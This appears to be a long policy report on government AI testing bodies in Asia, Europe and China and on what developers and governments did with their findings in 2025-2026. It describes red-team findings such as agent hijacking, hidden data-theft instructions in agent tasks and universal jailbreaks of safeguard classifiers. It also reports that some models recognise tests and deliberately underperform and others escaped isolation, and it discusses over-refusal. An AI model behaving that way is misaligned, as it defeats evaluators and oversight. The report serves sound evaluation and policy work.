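Japan's AI Safety Institute has its secretariat in the IPA, a government agency for information technology. Japan AISI (2026) lists 13 participating ministries and agencies, including the police and the agriculture ministry, and five research and technology bodies. The institute is not a regulator and can't issue fines or approvals, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*.

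Japan's AI Safety Institute is small. A comparison by Japan's Cabinet Office lists 31 staff, some of whom also hold posts elsewhere, and a supplementary budget of 380 million yen, or about £1.9 million at the document's exchange rate. For UK AISI, it lists around 200 people as of September 2025 and privileged access to the best models, an advantage it doesn't list for Japan. A government draft in December 2025 planned to double the Japanese staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*, and the prime minister has talked of reaching about 200.

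The institute publishes a testing tool called the AI Safety Evaluation Environment. Japan AISI (2026) presents it as a way to avoid both unsafe AI and AI so cautious that people stop using it. One of the five partner bodies, the communications research institute NICT, is working with two Japanese companies on a platform that will continually test models with borderline questions. They hope to have it running in the fiscal year that starts in April 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026).

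Singapore's institute is based at Nanyang Technological University, in a research centre that started in 2022 with S$50 million. It ran most of the multilingual tests described below, using Moonshot, an open-source toolkit. In June 2026 the country's media and technology regulator signed a memorandum with Microsoft to explore ways of getting frontier models for testing, according to *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). This is a much weaker commitment than CAISI's agreement with Microsoft. Singapore has also begun to accredit private testing firms, in what the AI Verify Foundation (2026) calls the first programme of its kind in Asia.

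Korea set up its institute inside a state electronics research institute in November 2024 and planned for about 30 staff. The institute has had a legal basis in the AI Basic Act since January 2026. It worked with Singapore AISI to test whether AI agents leak data during 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks. Agents sometimes completed a task correctly but mishandled the data, so a test that checked only the final answer would have passed them. In October 2026, the Korean and Japanese institutes held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 participants. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* that the Koreans presented their work on multimodal red-teaming, which attacks models with more than text.

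The Canadian institute is part of the federal innovation department and started with C$50 million over five years. It has contributed language analysis and methodology papers to the network's joint work. France's INESIA is not a separate legal entity. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat coordinates it, and existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency, supply its staff. For the 2025 joint exercise, the French testers ran a model on their own machines and tried a different way of grading it.

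The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and had more than 125 staff in 2025, though testing is only one of its jobs. Unlike the national institutes covered here, it can legally demand access to a general-purpose model. Its documented role in joint testing is more modest, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* gives the office as its example of a body that runs tests others designed.

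Australia ran models in the joint exercises before it had its own institute. The new Australian AI Safety Institute has since contributed to the network's guidance on automated tests, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. India has an institute but is not a member of the network, so other countries handled the Hindi and Telugu tests. Kenya is the network's only African member.

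### Two ways to be useful

UK AISI and CAISI test the most advanced models before release, so they can get a model changed before anyone is harmed, but they need expensive specialists and the developers' consent. The other bodies mostly specialise in languages, local harms, standards or finished products. They can do useful work with a few dozen people and published models. They find faults that a team of English-speaking hackers would probably miss, but usually find them after release.

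Accrediting private testers, as Singapore does, suits a small state because the testing firms' customers can pay for most of the work. But a government won't learn from this testing whether the model underlying a product can hack into a power company.

Claude Mythos Preview made that second question harder to leave to others. It prompted Singapore's talks with Microsoft. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* describes a plan Japan drafted in June 2026 to work more closely with foreign agencies and developers.

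### The international network

Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's stated mission is to advance AI safety, help governments understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest ways to reduce them (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

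After the British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names, members discussed doing the same for the network. The head of the Korean institute told Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, that some members objected and the proposal failed at a meeting in Canada in mid-2025. But in December, after talks in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

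The new name reflects the network's narrower focus on how to measure AI systems, which members can agree on more easily than on which risks matter. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists their points of agreement, including that testers should report uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. Members had not agreed on what testers should disclose or how to test a whole product instead of a model. CAISI supported this work, but NIST said the centre would also continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

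Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says members will next try to agree on further practices, particularly for testing agents.

### The joint exercises

The network has published three joint exercises, all conducted before its name changed. They are separate from the British and American pre-release tests of 2024.

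| Exercise | Models | Subject | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented answers, several languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards in 10 languages | Singapore, with Japan and Australia each repeating one language |
| July 2025, first part | Two unnamed models | Fraud and data leaks by agents in nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and Korea |
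| July 2025, second part | Two unnamed open-weight models | Hacking tasks | UK AISI, EU AI Office, Australia |

The first joint testing exercise was a pilot, and its report names only the three lead institutes. The report includes results for Swahili and Yoruba but documents no African role in analysing them.

For the second exercise, the institutes translated about 700 English prompts into nine languages, though some languages got only part of the set. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Singapore ran the two models and sent the answers to the other institutes, whose staff judged whether each one was acceptable. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. It doesn't reveal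 which was which, although anyone can download both models.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. English did worse than other languages on privacy, so developers' main language is not always the safest.

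The third exercise tested agents, which can use tools as well as answer questions. Singapore's part gave two models 156 tasks in each language, with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but the agent would come across a hidden instruction to steal data or need to notice that a file it was about to post contained a password. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% and 23%.

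These rates aren't comparable to those of the second exercise. The models and tasks were different, and an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use a tool. A pass rate of 46% therefore doesn't mean that the agent did something harmful in the other 54% of cases.

Comparisons between languages are also uncertain. The better model passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, a gap of 9.7 points. With 156 tasks and one run per language, the margin of error on that gap is about 11 points if the two sets of results are independent. Both sets contained the same tasks, so a paired comparison might narrow the margin, but gaps of this size aren't a sound basis for ranking languages.

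In the hacking part, three institutes ran two benchmarks, Cybench and the easier Intercode, with 10 attempts at each task. They wanted to learn which settings affect a score. The choice of benchmark mattered most, while changing the agent's prompt or removing one of its tools had no significant effect.

### What changed the scores

Translation can change what a prompt tests. In one prompt, copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to be a breach of copyright. The Canadian testers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that helped would not have broken Canadian law. Machine translations into Cantonese repeatedly lapsed into Mandarin, and a native speaker had to correct them heavily.

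Translating an agent's tasks is harder because its tools have to match the translated task. If a translator changes a name in the task but not in the simulated address book, the agent fails for a reason unrelated to safety. Weak language skills can also make a model look safe. The smaller model scored 8 points better in Farsi than in English on tasks about sensitive information. The Canadian testers traced this to failed tool use and expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

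Judge models, which grade other models' answers, were another source of error. In the second exercise, the judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones. The Japanese figure is larger than the gap between English and the other languages, so the judge's errors alone could have hidden that gap or created a false one. Its most common mistake was accepting answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help.

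Judges did worse when evaluating agents. The better of the two judges disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other disagreed on 23% to 41%. Both were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than people, so testers can't correct the scores by subtracting a constant.

French testers noticed that the judge had to decide whether a task was malicious before grading the agent, although the testers already knew the answer. Judges sometimes got this wrong, for example by treating a transfer from stolen accounts as harmless. The testers wrote a shorter prompt that removed the question, but tested it only as a proof of concept.

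Later research suggests that judge models can work in Indian languages if the grading is simple. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.63 across South Asian languages when the judge chose among four labels. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports 0.84 for Hindi when the only labels compared were safe and unsafe. Both studies graded written answers, which are easier to judge than an agent's long series of actions. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and these results show why that sample should include every language tested.

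Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, affected results in some tests but not in others. When testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15 on Intercode, one model tried many more approaches, but its average score fell by about 39%. The other model was barely affected, probably because its remaining settings limited the randomness. The report's closing advice swaps the two models by mistake. Korean testers also varied the temperature in the fraud and leak tasks and found no significant difference.

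Faulty tasks lowered scores too. The instructions for one hacking task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in 10 attempts. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts on Intercode and 40% of the other's. Some of those tasks were still solvable, so the environment may not have caused all of these failures.

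Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million per attempt hardly helped in 2025, because the model that most often reached the limit made little use of the extra tokens. UK AISI later found large gains from higher limits with newer models. Seah and colleagues had warned that more capable models might need more tokens, and advised testers to find the right limit for a comparable model first.

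### Can smaller countries rely on others' tests?

For some risks, countries can largely rely on tests run by another country's institute. If UK AISI finds that a model can take over a company network, the finding matters just as much in Kenya or Canada, and repeating a test that took five months to build would waste money. Safeguard tests transfer less well, because a refusal that holds in English may fail in Kiswahili. In the second exercise, the gap between the two models in Kiswahili reached 31 points on some categories, and Kenya could not have learned from English tests which model to avoid.

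Even a result that applies everywhere is hard to use without the details. Governments can share more with each other than they publish, but a developer's confidentiality terms may prevent a tester from passing on everything it learned. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from the Canadian institute, addresses part of this problem. It favours openness about a test's purpose and method, but would allow testers to withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks. Withholding that material from the public is sensible, but a partner institute needs some of it to check the result. The Japanese correction of GLM-5.3's score shows how much examining a log can change a conclusion.

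Taking part in a joint exercise doesn't necessarily give a country the means to test models independently. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined the roles of all ten members and found that the lead institutes always ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote 10 new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Canada, a much richer country, has no documented model runs either, so money alone doesn't explain the division of roles. The records can't show whether either country wanted a different role.

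The paper recommends giving every participant direct access to the models and letting each lead at least one part of the work. Direct access would be easy to arrange for open-weight models, but developers of closed models would have to agree to it, and most of the leading developers are American. Britain lost access to new models for 17 days in 2026 at the White House's request, despite having the largest testing institute and long relationships with the companies. A country with 31 testers has less to offer in return for access. Singapore's digital minister warned about relying on systems that countries "do not control and cannot fully inspect" (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*).

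A small institute can reduce this dependence by keeping a few people who can rerun public benchmarks on open-weight models, as Japan did, and by testing models in its own country's languages and public services. It will still learn about a new closed model's hacking abilities from others, possibly late. In November 2026, Japan planned to ask American AI companies for early access to data on software flaws, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. Such data would help Japan repair its systems even if it never tested the models that found the flaws.

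## State testing and security assessment in China

China does not belong to the international network, and its government does not have to ask developers for access. Companies usually have to register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. The CAC can therefore keep a service off the market, which UK AISI and CAISI cannot do. But the tests a service must pass mostly concern what the model writes about politics, discrimination and other people's rights, and barely cover weapons, hacking or loss of human control.

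### How a service gets registered

The duty comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in 2023. It applies to services that have "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). That wording is broad enough to cover almost any general chatbot.

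A developer must file its algorithm with the central regulator and its generative AI service with the provincial one, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). An app that simply calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a local registration, but it must then show users the model's name and its filing or registration number. In November 2026, Apple added a page to its developer site for compliance declarations covering AI apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

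The developer does most of the testing. It assesses its own model and submits the results, along with documents such as its blocked keywords, test questions and rules for labelling training data. Officials then run their own checks. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from the regulator's local offices were testing companies' models with batches of questions, many about Xi Jinping and other sensitive political subjects, and reviewing training data. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the process took months.

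The number of registered services rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 in December 2024, according to Cui (2025) in China Daily. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 by the end of 2025, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives 1,245 by 31 October 2026. Local offices had registered another 955 apps. The regulator thus cleared about 50 services a month in 2026, while UK AISI had tested just over 30 models in total by July. However, the kind of test involved in a Chinese filing takes far fewer resources.

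### The national standard

The main tests are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. An English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), is available from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended rather than mandatory. But according to its introduction, the standard supports the filing process, so a developer that ignores it risks its registration.

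The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
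| Violating others' rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failing sensitive services | 2 | Wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions (17 × 50 + 14 × 20). The bank must have at least 2,000, so the developer can choose the subjects of the other 870. The developer also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and has to update all of them at least once a month. The questions the model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and religious beliefs, so a chatbot can't pass by avoiding politics altogether.

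Some requirements apply only to the first two groups, and some are stricter for the first. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* concludes that political censorship is the standard's main priority.

Developers must also check their training data. If more than 5% of the content from a source is illegal or harmful, they can't use that source. Under the suggested method, people then inspect at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and 96% of those items must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that sample must pass. The standard also calls for developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors.

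### A model that fails by being too careful

Suppose a developer tests a text chatbot with the smallest samples the standard suggests. The results below are invented.

| Test | Sample | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content, checked by people | 1,000 | At least 90% clean | 914 clean (91.4%) | Pass |
| Content, checked by software | 1,000 | At least 90% clean | 907 clean (90.7%) | Pass |
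| Questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 291 refused (97%) | Pass |
| Questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 21 refused (7%) | Fail |

The model fails overall because it has to pass every test. For the model to pass, the developer must reduce its wrongful refusals from 21 to 15 while ensuring it still refuses at least 285 of the 300 questions in the row above. Without the last test, a model that refused everything would do very well, since a refusal rarely contains anything illegal.

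The pass marks apply to the average across all the risks, which is a serious weakness. If 50 of the 2,000 content questions concern promoting terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that got all 25 wrong would lose only 2.5 percentage points. The bank of questions to refuse may contain as few as 20 on terrorism out of 500, or about 12 in a sample of 300. A model that answered all 12 would lose 4 points and could still pass with 96%. In principle, a model that did well on everything else could promote terrorism whenever someone asked and still pass both tests, though an official who tried a few questions on the subject would probably notice.

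The 90% threshold applies to the model's raw output, before keyword lists or classifiers filter it, so users should see fewer bad answers than the score implies. However, the standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it. If a developer uses the same questions for both, the score will overstate the model's safety.

The drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, universities and state bodies. The companies' involvement probably made the tests more practical, but it also gave them a say in the scores they need to pass. CSET doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and update their models often.

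### Dangerous capabilities

The standard's 31 risks do not explicitly include biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. An answer explaining how to grow a pathogen could count as harmful to health or as "other" prohibited content, but the standard doesn't require any questions on the subject. It also doesn't measure whether a model's instructions would work, so a model that gives useless advice about a weapon can get the same mark as one that gives excellent advice.

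An earlier technical document, from February 2024, told developers to pay attention to whether models could deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons. It gave no details, and ChinaTalk reports that the draft national standard dropped the passage. The final standard kept the draft's focus on current harms, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise working on AI safety and governance.

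State-affiliated researchers have developed tests for these dangers separately from the registration process. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. The original framework covered whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity. CAICT's published results for 2025 were narrower. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* reports that the first update that year covered only hallucination (invented or false answers), and that all 15 models in CAICT's hallucination tests had hallucination rates above 10%. In November, CAICT published the full results of its security evaluation of coding models for the first time, according to AI Safety in China.

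CAICT broadened its tests again in February 2026. Version 2.0 of its benchmark added deception, loss of control, model self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as tests of agents. The first results that year covered agents running on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse malicious tasks reliably. AI Safety in China points out that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new framework, so CAICT may not have tested for loss of control even though the benchmark includes it. CAICT publishes its results without naming the models.

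Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) sorted models into green, yellow and red zones for seven kinds of risk. No model reached a red zone, and none reached the yellow zone for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. For biology and chemistry, where Concordia AI ran the tests, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. These results are much more useful than content scores because they concern what a model could help someone do.

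The laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covered hacking, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but not biology or chemistry. It made the hacking scenarios more complex and examined how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. The same month, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) presented another set of frontier risk tests in *ForesightSafety Bench*. Most of the team work at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

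The China AI Safety and Development Association sounds like the closest equivalent of UK AISI, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's self-described counterpart to the foreign institutes. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025. It has been more visible as a host and representative than as a tester. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reports that the association held the conference's first plenary on AI safety that July, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory publish their tests under their own names.

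Concordia AI runs its own monitoring platform. In May 2026, headlines in its *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled. By August, they reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

### Will the official tests catch up?

Official guidance now describes the same problems as British and American testers. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in September under the regulator's guidance. The framework warns that some models recognise a test and deliberately do worse, and that others have broken out of isolation and entered real outside systems. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, said in an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework isn't compulsory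 but that regulators can use it as a yardstick.

The testers have also gained influence over the standards. In March 2026 TC260 set up an AI safety working group chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, with a vice-chair from CAICT. At its first meeting Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. Yet TC260's priorities for the year, published days later, included agent safety and guardrails but not weapons or loss of control.

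Other officials are still mainly building content and reliability tests. In July a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting partners for a new benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's subjects as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the national standard.

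### What the power to block can reach

China's system shows that a government can require tests before release without stopping its AI industry. More than a thousand services have passed, and Chinese developers still compete with the best in the world. This is weaker evidence that compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities would be workable, because those tests require far more resources. A developer can put 1,000 questions to a chatbot in a day, whereas a realistic cyber range takes months to build.

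The power also covers public services better than it covers models. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programming interface, which a developer that only publishes a model's weights doesn't do. The regulator could in theory bar a chatbot in China while people abroad download the model behind it. Even for a registered service, the standard calls for the developer to have a process for reassessing the service in-house after an important update, which is much less than a new official test.

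Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess open-source models and track their spread. They want a permanent risk assessment centre that would treat models differently according to their abilities and how widely they could spread. TC260's framework acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers can't repair every copy.

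Z.ai itself decided to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, the clearest recent example of a delay over hacking ability. It used the time for safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI set out a broader approach in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which proposes how developers could manage the risks of such releases. The framework is voluntary, so another developer could publish equally capable weights without waiting.

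Outsiders can't tell how often the state has blocked or delayed a service. The regulator announces completed filings, but not refusals, waiting times or scores. The 1,245 completed filings could have come from 1,300 applications or from 5,000. The public list also doesn't show whether officials tested a particular model for anything beyond content.

Companies' own publications fill little of this gap. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31, nine of which had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested many of the others privately, and any offered to the public in China probably went through the regulator's process too. But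 a foreign government deciding whether to allow one of these models would usually have to run its own tests.

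## What developers and governments did with the findings

Unlike China's regulator, British and American testers can only report what they find, so a test's effect depends on what the developer or another part of government does next. Government tests clearly led to several fixes, but no public case shows one stopping a release on its own. Government tests played either a small or an unknown role in two limited releases and one withdrawal in 2026.

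### Repairs in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the clearest case, which involves ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and websites for its user. In July, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in the product. The testers first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with agent hijacking in an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

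The test caused this repair, but the repair came after release because CAISI had used its early access to learn how the system worked and then attacked the released version. A report finished on launch day would not have included the flaws.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, attacking its safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers sent more than a dozen detailed reports and met OpenAI's staff about once a week. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its rules, or retrained its classifiers. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to build a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful answers. They also set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they succeeded. OpenAI gives no success rates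 or repair times for these findings.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the company's classifiers. Government testers found ways to mislead the classifiers and to disguise harmful requests from them. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses. One universal jailbreak exposed a more general fault, so the company restructured the safeguard instead of just blocking that attack. When it published the account, Anthropic was still using another universal jailbreak, recently produced by the testers' automated system, to improve its defences.

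Anthropic doesn't give success rates or repair times either. It doesn't separate the American findings from the British ones, or the flaws found before a launch from those found afterwards, so readers can't tell how many users were exposed to flaws before they were fixed.

Both accounts come from companies that chose what to include, though the institutes had a chance to object. UK AISI welcomed the two posts in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. NIST credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" but referred readers to the companies for details.

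### Two limited releases

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The system card attributed this decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave the model to companies that could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. UK AISI's hacking tests that month also showed that the model was unusually capable, but Anthropic presented the decision as its own.

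The American government had more influence over who received the model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Project Glasswing began with 12 American technology and financial firms and added about 40 software companies after Anthropic consulted security agencies. Officials later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that they suspected of ties to China. A source close to the company said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The episode still damaged trust between Anthropic and the security agencies. A capability test could not have settled the dispute, because it was about which customers had access.

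OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 for a different reason. On 24 June 2026, Sam Altman told staff that the government had asked for a staggered launch. In a memo quoted in *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO* (Riley, 2026), he wrote that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview, and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. The request grew out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. OpenAI's public announcement of the preview on 26 June was milder than the memo, saying only that the company had told the government which partners were participating.

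OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do before the launch. Neither side has published a test result that explains the request, and Riley found it unclear what the vetting involved. The timing suggests another explanation. The government had forced two of Anthropic's models offline less than two weeks before Altman spoke to staff, so OpenAI had good reason to agree to a short delay whatever the tests showed. GPT-5.6 Sol was generally available by July.

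### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and when its classifiers detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 had the hacking safeguards lifted and was available only to Glasswing partners.

*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, disclosed that UK AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 during a brief initial test before the launch. Anthropic released the model anyway, arguing that no developer can rule out such jailbreaks and that it had tried to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time. This is a rare public example of a developer launching a model after a government tester had reported a weakness in it. At the end of June,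 Anthropic said that nobody had yet completed a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

The American government did not object either. Anthropic had told officials about the planned launch several times, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The trouble began after the release, when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem on a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to raise it with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

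| Date in 2026 (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Jassy speaks to Bessent |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to an Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an export-control order from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
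| 16 June | Talks in Washington have reached an impasse |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

Under the order, Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

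Amazon may not have acted alone. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had run its tests at the White House's request. If the White House did request them, the trigger was closer to a government test than it appears.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the night of the order, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a fuller account from Anthropic, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave other models the same task. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities,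 and all eight it named, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

Officials considered the bypass much more serious than Anthropic did. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the bypass opened up the full hacking ability of Mythos 5. This contradicts Anthropic's account, in which the bypass exposed no ability specific to Mythos.

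Anthropic's account has more published support. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). But researchers also argued in the letter, CyberScoop reported, that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". That is a more modest assessment than Anthropic's own at launch, when it called Mythos 5 the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity.

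Even if Mythos 5 was far ahead of its rivals, the government's case depended on whether the bypass gave Fable 5 users that extra ability. Anthropic ran the most detailed published tests of that question.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter said officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dawn. That reason had little to do with Amazon. Other officials blamed Anthropic's conduct, telling Fox Business that the company had dismissed their first warnings and could have avoided the order by engaging more seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call had contained only a demand to remove the model, with no details, and that the company had never refused to fix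 anything.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave a House committee a third explanation. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether the bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

The published evidence suggests that CAISI's tests did not lead to the order. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gives no dates for the two tests. If CAISI tested the original safeguards before 12 June, the department seems to have acted despite a favourable result. If it tested them later, the order must have rested on some other assessment. CAISI could also have warned about the model's underlying abilities while approving of its safeguards, in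 which case Kessler and Anthropic would both be right. If CAISI's tests did lead to the order, this would be the strongest example yet of a government test leading to restrictions on a model.

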